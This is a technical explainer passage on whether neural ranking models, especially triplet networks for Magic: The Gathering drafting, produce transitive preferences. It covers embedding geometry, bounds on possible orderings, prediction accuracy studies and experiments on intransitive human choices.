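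Rigutini and colleagues proved that this network can approximate almost any comparison with the required symmetry, including cyclic ones. The order in which a program sorts the objects can therefore affect the result. To measure this effect, they shuffled the same objects in different ways and tried several sorting algorithms. The results were usually identical, and the exceptions differed by only one to five positions in 1,000. They concluded that the network learns transitivity easily if the training data support it.

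The test is indirect, however. Sorting 1,000 objects takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, so each run checks only about 2% of the pairs. Stable results suggest that cycles were rare or involved objects close together in the ranking, but they do not rule cycles out.

Damke and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ranking Structured Objects with Graph Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches more directly. They used a shared network to embed graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and passed the embeddings either to DirectRanker or to the comparison network from SortNet. Only DirectRanker guaranteed transitivity, although both used the same kind of shared embedding. SortNet's network becomes a DirectRanker if the weights that mix the two objects are zero, which restores the separation in Tesauro's design.

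Damke and Hüllermeier tested DirectRanker and SortNet on five datasets with three kinds of graph network. The correct rankings came from numerical properties such as solubility, so the preferences were transitive by construction. DirectRanker's rankings agreed better with the correct ones in nine of the 15 comparisons and SortNet's in five, with one tie, and many of the differences were small. Damke and Hüllermeier suggest that SortNet, the more flexible network, performed about as well because each graph appeared in many training pairs, about 40 on average in four of the datasets and six in the other. With fewer pairs, it might have learned cycles that the correct rankings did not contain. They recommend DirectRanker where transitivity is a safe assumption, because a program can use the network to score each graph once and then sort the graphs by score.

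### Conditions in practice

The proof assumes that an option's number stays the same from one comparison to the next. A program can break this assumption in several ways, such as through *dropout*, a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero on each pass. Bertram and colleagues used a share of one half in their comparison of the triplet and twin networks. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but if it stays on, the same card gets a different embedding each time, and separate comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with A can form a cycle. Scoring each card once and sorting the results would still give a ranking, but a second run might give a different one.

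An option's number also must not depend on the other inputs the network processes at the same time. *Batch normalisation*, another common technique, rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread across a group of inputs. During training, a card's embedding therefore depends on the other cards in the group. After training, programs usually use stored averages instead, which removes the dependence. Bertram and colleagues did not use batch normalisation because it did not seem to help.

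All the comparisons must also use the same context, which in a draft changes after every pick. If a model also takes the pack's contents as input, they become part of the context. The ranking within each pack is still transitive, but the order of two cards may reverse when they appear together in another pack.

Finally, the program needs a consistent rule for ties. Two cards at exactly the same distance from the anchor are equally good under the model, and listing tied cards in a fixed order, such as alphabetically, keeps the ranking transitive. If the program instead tosses a coin for each pair, three tied cards form a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, a 25% chance.

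Treating near-ties as ties can cause the same problem. Suppose cards A, B and C are at distances of 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16, and the program picks the closer card unless the distances differ by less than 0.1, in which case it picks the cheaper one. If C is the cheapest and A the most expensive, the program ranks B above A and C above B on price. But the distances of A and C differ by 0.16, so it ranks A above C on distance, which completes a cycle.

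## What sharing one network between contexts and options adds

The 2021 model uses the same network to embed decks and cards, although transitivity within a context does not require this. This sharing ties the positions of some decks to those of cards, which limits how preferences can change from one deck to another. The number of coordinates in the embedding also limits these changes, whether or not decks and cards share a network.

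### A deck of one card

The network receives a deck as a list of 265 counts and a card as a list with a single 1. After the first pick, the deck holds only one card, c, so its list is identical to the list for c. With dropout switched off, the network gives the deck and the card the same embedding, and the distance between them is zero. If the next pack contains another copy of c, the model must rank that copy first, or tied for first if another card has the same embedding.

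This is true for any weights, so no training data can change it. Suppose every player who held c and saw a second copy took another card p instead. In each of these triplets, c is both the anchor and the rejected card. Leaving dropout aside, the loss is d(c, p) − 0 + 1, which is at least 1. Training can reduce it only by moving p towards c. Even if p reached c, the two cards would only tie, and the model would then rate them equally for every other deck.

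A second copy is sometimes a good pick in drafting, but not always the best one. The problem is clearer with share portfolios, another application that Bertram and colleagues suggest in the companion paper. For an investor who holds one share, a model with this encoding would always recommend buying more of it, ahead of any share that might spread the risk. In the first paper, they say the identical embeddings may be why their model is least accurate at the second pick, and suggest training a separate network for decks of one card.

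The other cards in the second pack are affected too, because the model ranks them by their distance from c. A card can fit the deck {c} only if it lies near c, and cards near each other get similar ratings for all decks. So a card that complements c but otherwise suits quite different decks from c has no good position in the embedding.

The restriction does not apply to larger decks, because their lists differ from any single card's list. For example, a deck with two copies of c has a 2 in its list, which no single card's list contains. The restriction therefore applies to only one of a player's 42 choices in a draft. It would apply to every choice in a problem where each context is itself one of the options, such as choosing the next song to play after the current one.

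### Three decks and three cards

Distance is symmetric, so card b fits the deck {a} exactly as well as card a fits the deck {b}. This rules out the following pattern:

- holding a, the player prefers b to c
- holding b, the player prefers c to a
- holding c, the player prefers a to b

Each preference belongs to a different context, so the pattern does not violate transitivity. To see why the model cannot produce it, let a, b and c also stand for the three embeddings, each of which serves both for a card and for the deck that holds only that card. The preferences then require

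d(a, b) < d(a, c)

d(b, c) < d(b, a)

d(c, a) < d(c, b)

Since d(a, c) = d(c, a), and likewise for the other pairs, we can join the three inequalities into a chain:

d(a, b) < d(a, c) < d(b, c) < d(a, b)

The distance between a and b would have to be smaller than itself. The same argument applies to a ring of any length in which each card's holder prefers the next card to the previous one.

The model gives each pair of cards one number, and each of the three decks is a comparison between two of those numbers. As with three options in one context, the model can produce six of the eight combinations of preferences, but not the two circular ones.

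Whether the restriction does harm depends on the application. A listener who plays a three-song record on repeat wants b after a, c after b and a after c, a pattern the restriction excludes. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) describes word embeddings as a preference model in which each word "prefers" words with similar meanings. A symmetric measure seems reasonable there, because similarity of meaning is roughly symmetric.

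It also suits the assumption behind the drafting model. Bertram and colleagues assume that a player picks the card that gives the resulting set the highest value under an unknown function u. Adding b to {a} gives the same set as adding a to {b}, so the three preferences would require

u({a, b}) > u({a, c}) > u({b, c}) > u({a, b})

which is also impossible. The twin network scores the resulting deck, so it rules out the pattern for the same reason. The symmetry can therefore conflict with players' preferences only if they care about more than the cards they end up with, such as the order in which they took them. The zero distance has no such justification, because nothing in the definition of u makes two copies of c the best pair.

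For larger decks, the triplet network no longer enforces this consistency. Adding b to {x, a} and adding a to {x, b} both give {x, a, b}, but the model computes the two fits from different anchors. The twin network gives both results the same score.

With enough dimensions, sharing one network restricts the rankings for one-card decks only by making each card's distance to itself zero and the distance between two cards the same in both directions. If all the cards lie almost equally far apart, small shifts can put the distances between pairs in any order.

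### Separate encoders

A separate encoder for decks removes both restrictions. Suppose cards a, b and c lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The deck encoder can place deck {a} at the position of card b, {b} at c and {c} at a. Each deck is then at distance 0 from the card its holder wants and at distance 1 from the other two. This produces the excluded pattern, and a second copy of the held card no longer ranks first.

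The 2024 models can embed a card c differently from the deck {c} that contains only that card. In the version that keeps a shared final network, Bertram and colleagues first process decks with convolutional layers that are not applied to single cards, so the shared network receives different inputs for {c} and c.

The original design could get the same freedom without a second encoder. Adding a 266th entry to the list, set to 1 for decks and 0 for cards, would make {c} and c different inputs to a single network. Sharing weights causes the restrictions only because these inputs are identical in the original design.

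A different measure of fit may remove only one of the two restrictions. Cosine keeps both, because it is symmetric and the cosine of an embedding with itself is 1, the highest possible value. The plain inner product of embeddings of any length allows another card to beat the second copy. If c is at (1, 0) and b is at (2, 0), the inner product of c with b is 2, while that of c with itself is 1. The pattern with three decks remains impossible because the inner product is also symmetric.

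### Ideal points

In all these models that rank by distance, the cards keep fixed positions and only the anchor moves when the deck changes. Psychologists and political scientists have long used the same geometry in *ideal-point models*, where a person and the options are points in space and the person prefers whichever option is nearer. In models of voting, the coordinates are usually positions on political issues. In the drafting model, the deck corresponds to the voter and the cards to the candidates, but the coordinates come from training and need not have any meaning.

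The psychologist Clyde Coombs developed the version in which people and options all lie on one line. Suppose options A, B, C and D are at 0, 2, 5 and 9, and a person's ideal point is at 4. The distances are 4, 2, 1 and 5, so the person ranks the options C, B, A, D. Coombs described this as folding the line at the ideal point, which puts the options on both sides into a single order. Recovering the line from many people's rankings is called *unfolding*.

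As the ideal point moves along the line, the ranking changes only when the point crosses the midpoint between two options. Four options have six midpoints, so a fixed arrangement of them can produce at most seven of the 24 possible orders as the context varies. One dimension is still enough to reproduce any single ranking, since we can place the options at increasing distances from the ideal point.

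### Counting the possible orders

In two dimensions, the points equally far from two options form a straight line, and crossing it swaps those options in the ranking. Four options have six such lines. The three lines for any three options meet at one point, because a point equally far from A and B, and from B and C, is also equally far from A and C. The six lines therefore divide the plane into fewer than the 22 regions that six lines in general position would create.

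If the three lines of equal distance between pairs of three options did not meet at a point, they would enclose a small triangle where the preferences formed a cycle, which distances cannot produce. Four options contain four sets of three, so four of the 22 possible regions disappear and 18 remain. Each region corresponds to one order, so a two-dimensional embedding allows at most 18 of the 24 orders of four options.

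A pack of 15 cards gives 105 lines, which could form 5,566 regions in general position. Removing one region for each of the 455 sets of three cards leaves 5,111, out of about 1.3 trillion possible orders of the cards.

The general formula comes from a 1977 paper by Good and Tideman, who were studying voting. As Zaslavsky (2002), in *Perpendicular Dissections of Space*, states it, the maximum number of orders of n options in d dimensions is

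s(n, n) + s(n, n − 1) + … + s(n, n − d)

Here s(n, k) is a *Stirling number of the first kind*, the number of ways to rearrange n objects so that the moves form exactly k closed loops. An object that stays in place counts as a loop. For four objects, the numbers for four, three, two and one loops are 1, 6, 11 and 6. The first three add up to 18, the maximum for two dimensions, and all four add up to 24.

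Zaslavsky found an oversight in the original proof but confirmed the result with a new proof. Others had reached the formula independently. *Euclidean preferences in the plane under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2022) traces it to Bennett and Hays in 1960, and Smith (2014) rediscovered it before learning of the earlier work.

For a pack of 15 cards, the formula gives these maxima:

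| Dimensions | Possible orders | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 1 in 12 billion |
| 2 | 5,111 | 1 in 256 million |
| 3 | 148,436 | 1 in 8.8 million |
| 10 | 234 billion | 18% |
| 12 | 937 billion | 72% |
| 13 | 1.22 trillion | 93% |
| 14 | 1.31 trillion | 100% |

n − 1 dimensions are enough for every order of n options, because all n points can then be equally far from each other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. Smith points out that every order must then be possible by symmetry, since the options' positions are interchangeable. With one dimension fewer, we can arrange all but one of the options this way and put the last at the centre. The central option can take any place in the ranking except the last, so 13 dimensions rule out exactly one fifteenth of the orders of 15 cards.

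Some arrangements of points allow far fewer orders than the maximum. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in R^d*, proved that the minimum for n points is 2n − 2 orders in any number of dimensions, or 28 for a pack of 15. Points spaced evenly along a line reach this minimum because many of their midpoints coincide.

The choice of distance also affects which orders are possible. Escoffier and colleagues studied Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each coordinate. In the plane, it allows 19 orders of four options, one more than straight-line distance. But at most four options can come last, however many there are. Straight-line distance has no such limit, since options placed around a circle can each be last for some anchor.

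### Fitting many contexts at once

Even a dataset with few different rankings may not fit, because one set of option positions has to work for all of them. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) showed in *Euclidean preferences* that any set of rankings of A options by I people can be fitted with a number of dimensions equal to the smaller of I and A − 1. In a draft, each deck counts as a person. Three decks never need more than three dimensions, and no number of decks needs more than 14 to rank the same 15 cards. The largest model of Bertram and colleagues has 256 dimensions, so the number of dimensions does not restrict it within a single pack. Fitting every possible set of rankings of all 265 cards could take up to 264.

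A simple pattern shows why the number has to grow. Suppose four decks rank cards a, b, c and d as follows:

- a, b, c, d
- b, c, d, a
- c, d, a, b
- d, a, b, c

No arrangement in two dimensions can produce all four rankings, even though it may allow 18 orders. Thorburn and colleagues call this a *circulant pathology* and cite a proof by Bogomolnaia and Laslier that k rankings of k options in such a ring never fit into k − 2 dimensions. For example, three such rankings of three cards can't fit on a line, because each card comes last in one of the rankings and only the two cards at the ends of the line can be last.

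Thorburn and colleagues used the pattern to estimate how often ideal-point models fail. They assumed that each person's ranking is drawn at random from all possible orders, and calculated a lower bound on the probability that the pattern appears somewhere in the data. When the number of dimensions is much smaller than the numbers of people and options, almost every set of rankings contains it. People's preferences are far from random, so this result is a better measure of the model's flexibility than of its likely error on real data.

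Checking whether real rankings fit a given number of dimensions is difficult. Peters (2017), in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences*, showed that the problem is NP-hard for any fixed number of dimensions above one, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If a trained network gets some preferences wrong, it is therefore hard to tell whether training missed a better arrangement or the embedding had too few dimensions.

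### When the limits help and when they distort

These limits let a model apply what it learns in one context to others. If four cards lie on a line in the order A, B, C, D and a player picks A over B, the anchor must be to the left of the midpoint between A and B. Every other midpoint is further right, so the player must rank the cards A, B, C, D, and one observed choice determines all six comparisons. If the four cards were instead equally far from one another in three dimensions, the same choice would leave 12 of the 24 orders possible.

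Each of the 265 one-card decks can be combined with any of the 264 other cards, which makes 69,960 combinations. If fit is symmetric, so that the fit of b to {a} equals the fit of a to {b}, a model has only half as many values to learn, and records of players who held a also provide evidence about players who held b. A two-dimensional embedding reduces the whole table to 530 coordinates. These constraints are useful when most contexts are rare, as long as the real preferences roughly follow them.

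When they do not, the model generalises incorrectly. Two-colour cards are a plausible example. In the plot by Bertram and colleagues, they lay between the clusters of their colours. Suppose a white card is at (−1, 0), a blue card at (1, 0) and a white-blue card halfway between them at (0, 0). For a red-green deck, the white-blue card should probably rank last, because playing it would require two colours the deck lacks. But a point halfway between two others is never the furthest of the three from any anchor. If the deck is at (0, 2), the white-blue card is 2 away and the other two are 2.24 away, so the white-blue card ranks first.

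Moving the white-blue card to (0, −1) would put it last for this deck but also change its rank for some other decks. Extra dimensions make it easier to find a position that works for every deck. In the experiments of Bertram and colleagues, accuracy kept improving up to about 128 dimensions, far more than the 14 that are enough to allow every possible order of a single pack. One likely reason is that the same 265 points are used for every pack and every deck.

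Elections provide a direct test of ideal-point models. Henry and Mourifié (2013), in *Euclidean revealed preferences*, tested the spatial voting model on three national elections in the United States and strongly rejected it each time. They also calculated how much voters would have to differ in ways the model leaves out for it to fit the data. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, cite a growing body of work finding that models with few dimensions fit poorly, even in politics, where researchers typically use one to three.

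## How well the model predicts human card choices

In 2021, Bertram and colleagues tested their model on the 20% of the 107,949 DraftSim drafts held out from training. The main measure is *top-one accuracy*, the share of picks in which the player took the card nearest the deck in the embedding. A second measure, *pick distance*, is how many places the player's card falls below the top of the model's ranking.

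Random picking has a top-one accuracy of 22%. This is well above 1 in 15 because packs shrink as players take cards, and because the figure includes the last card of each pack, which any program gets right. Without the last card, the accuracy would be 16.6%.

### The results of 2021

The table combines the results of the first paper with those of Bertram and colleagues' companion paper, which added RankNet.

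| Model | Top-one accuracy | Average pick distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 22.15% | not given |
| Rules based on expert ratings | 44.54% | 1.62 |
| NNetBot | 48.67% | 1.48 |
| Triplet network, 2 dimensions | 53.69% | 0.98 |
| RankNet (twin network) | 69.09% | 0.80 |
| Triplet network, 256 dimensions | 83.78% | 0.25 |

The largest triplet network was 35 percentage points more accurate than NNetBot, the earlier network that scores every card in the set at once. The triplet network's mistakes were also smaller. It was wrong on 16% of picks, and its average distance over all picks was 0.25, so when it was wrong, the player's card was on average about 1.5 places from the top, compared with 2.9 places for NNetBot.

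The triplet network needed less than a quarter of one pass through the data, while NNetBot trained for 20 passes. However, each pick gives the triplet network up to 14 examples and NNetBot only one. Bertram and colleagues did not tune most settings, such as the network size and learning rate, and expected a systematic search to improve the results.

The companion paper concludes that the triplet design is probably better suited than the twin design to adding items to a set, but the experiment does not isolate the reason. The triplet network has 256 outputs, while the twin network has one, which must lie between −1 and 1. This limit keeps the twin network's loss at or above 0.13, even on pairs it ranks correctly by the widest possible gap, so easy pairs keep influencing its training. A twin network without the limit might have done better. With only two dimensions, the triplet network was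 15 points less accurate than RankNet.

### The number of dimensions

Bertram and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly up to about 32 dimensions, then more slowly, and stopped improving at about 128. All these networks had the same short training, so the comparison does not show whether the smaller ones would have matched the larger ones with longer training.

Two dimensions were enough to beat NNetBot, although they allow only a tiny fraction of the possible orders of a pack. Top-one accuracy depends only on which card comes first, and a two-dimensional embedding can put any card first for some deck, because an anchor placed on a card is nearest to that card. The restriction mostly affects the order of the remaining cards and how the first card changes from deck to deck.

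RankNet outputs a single number, which it computes anew for each combination of deck and card. This output is not comparable to a one-dimensional embedding, where each card keeps the same position for every deck.

### Accuracy over the course of a draft

NNetBot and the other earlier programs were most accurate at the start and end of each pack and least accurate in the middle. The triplet network's accuracy stayed fairly stable through most of a pack, but it had a low point at the second pick of the draft. Bertram and colleagues suggest this may be because a one-card deck has the same embedding as the card itself.

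Bertram and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their 2024 model, which first processes decks and cards through separate encoders, offers some indirect support. They report that it was more accurate at the start and end of each pack than in the middle, and they mention no low point at the second pick. But the card descriptions and most of the training data had also changed. The second pick is one of 45, so even getting it wrong every time would lower average accuracy by only about two percentage points.

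Accuracy at different stages is hard to compare because the number of cards changes. Ward corrects for this with the formula

(accuracy − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the accuracy of random picking at that stage. A model that is right 50% of the time with 15 cards on offer scores 0.46. With two cards left, it would need to be right 73% of the time for the same score.

On three card sets left out of its training, DraftFM matched 49% to 59% of players' choices at the first pick of a pack and 72% to 87% when two cards were left. Much of that rise comes from having fewer cards to choose from. After correcting for pack size, accuracy fell over the first four or five picks and then rose for most of the pack. Ward points out that the experiment cannot identify the cause, though one possibility is that the growing deck gives the model more information.

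### An unusually predictable card set

The 2021 results all come from one card set, Core Set 2019 (M19). In 2024, Bertram and colleagues trained a single model on M19 and 12 other sets. On new drafts, it correctly predicted 86.31% of picks for M19 but only 63% to 67% for each of the others. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the cards or the data.

The data for the other sets come from 17Lands, a website that collects draft records from online *Magic* players who install its tracking program. M19 supplied 29.1 million of the 75 million training picks, far more than any other set, but the amount of data is probably not the main reason for the difference in accuracy. The model's accuracy was 63% on the largest 17Lands set, which had 7.9 million training picks, and 66% on the smallest, which had 0.7 million.

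Prices may explain part of the difference. Bertram and colleagues noted in 2021 that card prices could influence picks, but DraftSim users have no reason to take a card for its price because the simulator has no market for its cards.

The M19 data may also include picks by computer players. The training set has 29.1 million picks. All eight seats in 80% of the drafts would produce 29.0 million, while one seat per draft would produce only 3.6 million, which suggests that the data cover every seat. Bertram and colleagues describe the drafts as human, but a simulator can fill seats with programs. If DraftSim filled seats this way, much of the 2021 test measured how well a network learns a program's rules, which are likely to be more consistent than people's choices. The comparison with NNetBot would then be fair only if both studies tested the same seats.

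For either reason, the 84% figure is a poor guide to how well such models predict people in general. On 17Lands data, the triplet network also loses its large lead over conventional networks. Ward cites conventional networks, each trained on a single card set, that match about 70% of picks. This is slightly more than the triplet networks achieve, though the card sets may differ.

### Card descriptions and losses

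Most of the 2024 experiments used 17Lands data from one 302-card set, Kamigawa: Neon Dynasty (NEO). Bertram and colleagues trained triplet networks on this set with different card descriptions, then tested them on new NEO drafts and on other sets.

| Card description | New NEO drafts | Sets not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| One place per card | 67.80% | not possible |
| Random numbers | 67.87% | 23.79% |
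| Picture | 68.09% | 31.10% |
| Features and rules text | 67.76% | 33.57% |
| Usage statistics | 64.73% | 42.14% |
| All except random numbers and one place per card | 68.00% | 42.87% |

For cards in the training data, the description made little difference. Even random numbers worked, because they identify each card and the network can learn from the picks how good that card is. Only two short descriptions, the 16 usage statistics and a version of the picture compressed to 32 numbers, did noticeably worse.

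In a separate study, Bertram and colleagues compared losses on the same set:

| Loss | Top-one accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adapted InfoNCE | 68.80% |
| InfoNCE with a sigmoid | 68.11% |
| Triplets, one random rejected card | 67.23% |
| Triplets, the rejected card nearest the deck | 66.56% |
| Triplets, all rejected cards | 65.98% |
| Standard InfoNCE | 54.24% |

Standard InfoNCE counts cards that were not on offer as rejected, and it also mishandles repeated cards. If two players in a batch took the same card, it counts that card as right for one deck and wrong for the other. The sigmoid version evaluates each deck-card pair separately, which handles repeated cards better but still includes cards that were not on offer. It came within a point of the adapted loss, so repeated cards seem to be the more serious problem.

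The adapted loss beat random triplets by 1.6 points. The test contained more than a million picks, so chance in the choice of test picks cannot explain the gap. However, the networks differed in structure as well as loss, because the triplet networks ended in layers shared by decks and cards and the InfoNCE networks did not. In the study of card descriptions, a triplet network that used features, text and pictures scored 67.81%, which would reduce the lead to one point. The result for all rejected cards is also hard to interpret because the batches were much smaller.

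### Cards absent from the training data

Networks trained only on NEO did poorly on other sets. When cards were represented by random numbers, accuracy was about the same as random picking, because random numbers contain no information about a new card. Training on more sets helped considerably. Bertram and colleagues trained a network on 75 million picks from 13 sets, and it correctly predicted 55.44% of picks in a fourteenth set, The Brothers' War.

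This network's card descriptions included usage statistics, such as how often people picked each card and how often they won with it. These statistics exist only after people have played with a set for some time. So although the network had never trained on picks from The Brothers' War, its input included a summary of how people had used that set's cards.

Further training on the new set, The Brothers' War, raised accuracy on that set to 62.27%, while average accuracy on the original 13 sets fell from 66.49% to 57.97%. A network that started from random weights eventually did as well on the new set but needed more training.

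In 2026, Ward tested how well a model can predict players' picks on the day a set is released. The model, DraftFM, receives only the information printed on the cards, not usage statistics. After training on 29 sets, it matched 50.8% of picks for The Brothers' War, 60.4% for Magic: Foundations and 56.7% for Marvel Super Heroes. These figures are about three points lower if picks with only one card left are excluded. On new drafts from the training sets, it matched 68.6%.

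For The Brothers' War, DraftFM was almost five points less accurate than the 2024 network, although it had trained on about twice as many picks. The missing statistics probably explain part of this gap, but the two models also differ in design. Ward used the three test sets to choose the size of DraftFM's network. This inflates the results, but probably only slightly, because the sizes differed in accuracy by less than one point on every set.

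### Accuracy and transitivity

The triplet network, RankNet and NNetBot all score cards one at a time, so their preferences are all transitive. The triplet network's accuracy is therefore not evidence that transitivity helps, and the difference in accuracy must come from something else, such as the training data, the loss or the way the networks represent decks.

UrzaGPT, the language model that reads the whole pack, is not restricted to one score per card. After training on a million picks, it matched 66.2% of human picks on NEO, compared with 68% for specialised models. Bertram did not check UrzaGPT's choices for cycles, and the models differ in too many other ways for the gap to show an effect of transitivity. Without training on drafts, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched 43% of human picks in a test of only 100.

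None of these studies counted cycles in the players' choices or compared the triplet network with an otherwise identical model that allows cycles. Such a comparison could keep the embedding network and replace the distance with the rotation used by Zhang and colleagues. Top-one accuracy alone might still not reveal a difference. If three weak cards formed a cycle, for example, the triplet network's error in ranking them would rarely change its top pick, because most packs contain a better card.

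### The ceiling set by inconsistent choices

No model can predict every pick, because people in the same situation choose differently. Suppose that with a certain deck and pack, 60% of players take card A, 30% take B and 10% take C. The best prediction is A, which is right 60% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is the share of players who take the most popular card, averaged over all situations in the test.

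Nobody knows this ceiling for the drafting data. Estimating it directly would require many picks with the same deck and the same pack, and these are rare after the start of a draft. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that two records can show different picks in the same situation, but they do not estimate how often this happens.

Models trained and tested on the same 17Lands sets mostly reach between 66% and 71% accuracy, according to Ward, despite large differences in design. They may be close to the highest accuracy possible, and they may also all lack the same information. Experienced players remember which cards they have passed on and which ones came back, and infer what their neighbours are collecting. DraftFM and the models of Bertram and colleagues take only the current pack and the cards held as input, so some choices that seem inconsistent from those inputs may have good reasons.

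### Matching picks and winning games

Players do not always pick the best card for winning. Some make mistakes, and others take a strong card they do not plan to use, to keep it from an opponent. Bertram and colleagues note that the DraftSim records contain no games, so nobody can tell from them how well the decks perform. A model that always picks the most popular card might draft better than a typical player because it avoids individual players' slips, but it would repeat any mistake that most players make.

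Ward therefore describes DraftFM as a model of behaviour. Its inputs include each player's experience and win rate, and a user can ask it to predict the choices of a strong player. At the first pick, DraftFM's corrected accuracy was 3 to 5 points lower for strong players than for players overall.

*Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"* (2026) presents a model that predicts a player's win rate from the packs the player saw and the cards the player chose. Researchers could use such a model to test whether a drafting program's picks lead to better decks, which top-one accuracy cannot measure.

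## Are human choices transitive?

A single draft pick cannot contain a cycle, because the picked card wins every comparison. Cycles can appear only when we combine several picks, which usually come from different players looking at different packs. A cycle in the combined picks may mean that one player has cyclic preferences, that consistent players disagree, or that the choice between two cards depends on what else is in the pack.

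The drafting studies did not count cycles, so the evidence comes from elsewhere, mostly from laboratory experiments in which people choose between gambles.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles on purpose in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). The experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
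|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so the same people might choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a. A program that treats near-ties as ties can produce a cycle in the same way.

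Tversky first invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight who already leaned towards this pattern. These students chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and also chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, each of them saw every pair 20 times, mixed with other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember.

Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another described following almost exactly the rule that Tversky had in mind and, when asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

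Tversky said he wanted to know whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether people are transitive in general. Selecting the students does not weaken the evidence about any one of them, but it means six out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. The choice of gambles mattered too. Of 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in chance.

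### Changing preferences

A person whose majority choices form a cycle may still have a transitive ranking at every moment. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who, for each meeting with an advisor, offers a choice between two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After 30 offers of each pair, the advisor has chosen A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times.

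The advisor always picks the nearer place but teaches in a different building each day. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. The drafting model has the same geometry, and the advisor's position corresponds to its anchor. The cycle appears because the student's tally leaves out the day, which is part of the context. Draft data could likewise contain cycles because the models' inputs leave out things that players know, such as which cards they passed earlier.

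Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test a different condition. Suppose a person has a strict ranking at every moment, but the ranking may change from one choice to the next. If the person ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and A is then above C. In general,

p(A, C) ≥ p(A, B) + p(B, C) − 1

This condition is called the *triangle inequality*. The advisor's choices satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, which is exactly how often the advisor picks A over C. Someone who chose A over B and B over C each 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time, would violate it, even though their choices would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

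Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight students had choice percentages that broke the inequality somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. The student with the 85% figures broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles. In the worst case, the student needed to choose a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times in 20, to be consistent with the other percentages, but did so three times. Deviations of this size are not surprising with so few choices per pair, and the test gave a p-value of 0.34.

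Researchers also disputed the statistics of Tversky's original test. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that Tversky had used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant under the right one. A Bayesian analysis by Myung and colleagues in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusion, but Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the alternative that people's rankings change.

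They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set of cash gambles with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student saw every pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, 23 satisfied all the inequalities exactly, and only two, both from the same student, violated them significantly. A test at the 5% level could produce up to two or three significant violations in 54 by chance.

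To check that the test could detect violations, they simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen patterns that break the inequalities, and the test rejected 77% of them. These patterns may not resemble the cycles people might have, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the test detects mild or occasional cycles.

### Errors and real cycles

The test can also miss cyclic preferences. Suppose a third of a group prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third has the opposite cycle, and the rest rank the options X, Y, Z. Then two thirds of the group prefer X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, taking each pair separately. These figures satisfy the triangle inequality and even strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) gives this example. The same thing can happen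 within one person whose preferences change.

In an earlier comment, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum questioned the assumption that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. The alternative is to ask each question twice, because a person with a cyclic preference should tend to repeat the same cycle, while errors should usually differ between the two occasions. Birnbaum's model estimates an error rate for each pair and the share of people with each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles.

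The data for the 2020 analysis came from Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick 11 sets of three gambles, with every pair presented twice. One of the sets was a control. In the set that produced the most cycles, each gamble had three equally likely outcomes:

| Gamble | Outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
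| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who always chooses the option more likely to pay more therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle.

Across the ten main sets, 26.5% of the students' answers formed cycles. That figure alone is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for every pair would give 25%. Repeated cycles are better evidence. In the set above, 119 of 200 answers were cyclic, and 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle both times. With coin tosses, only one or two students would repeat any particular cycle. In the control set, 6% of answers were cyclic and one student repeated a cycle.

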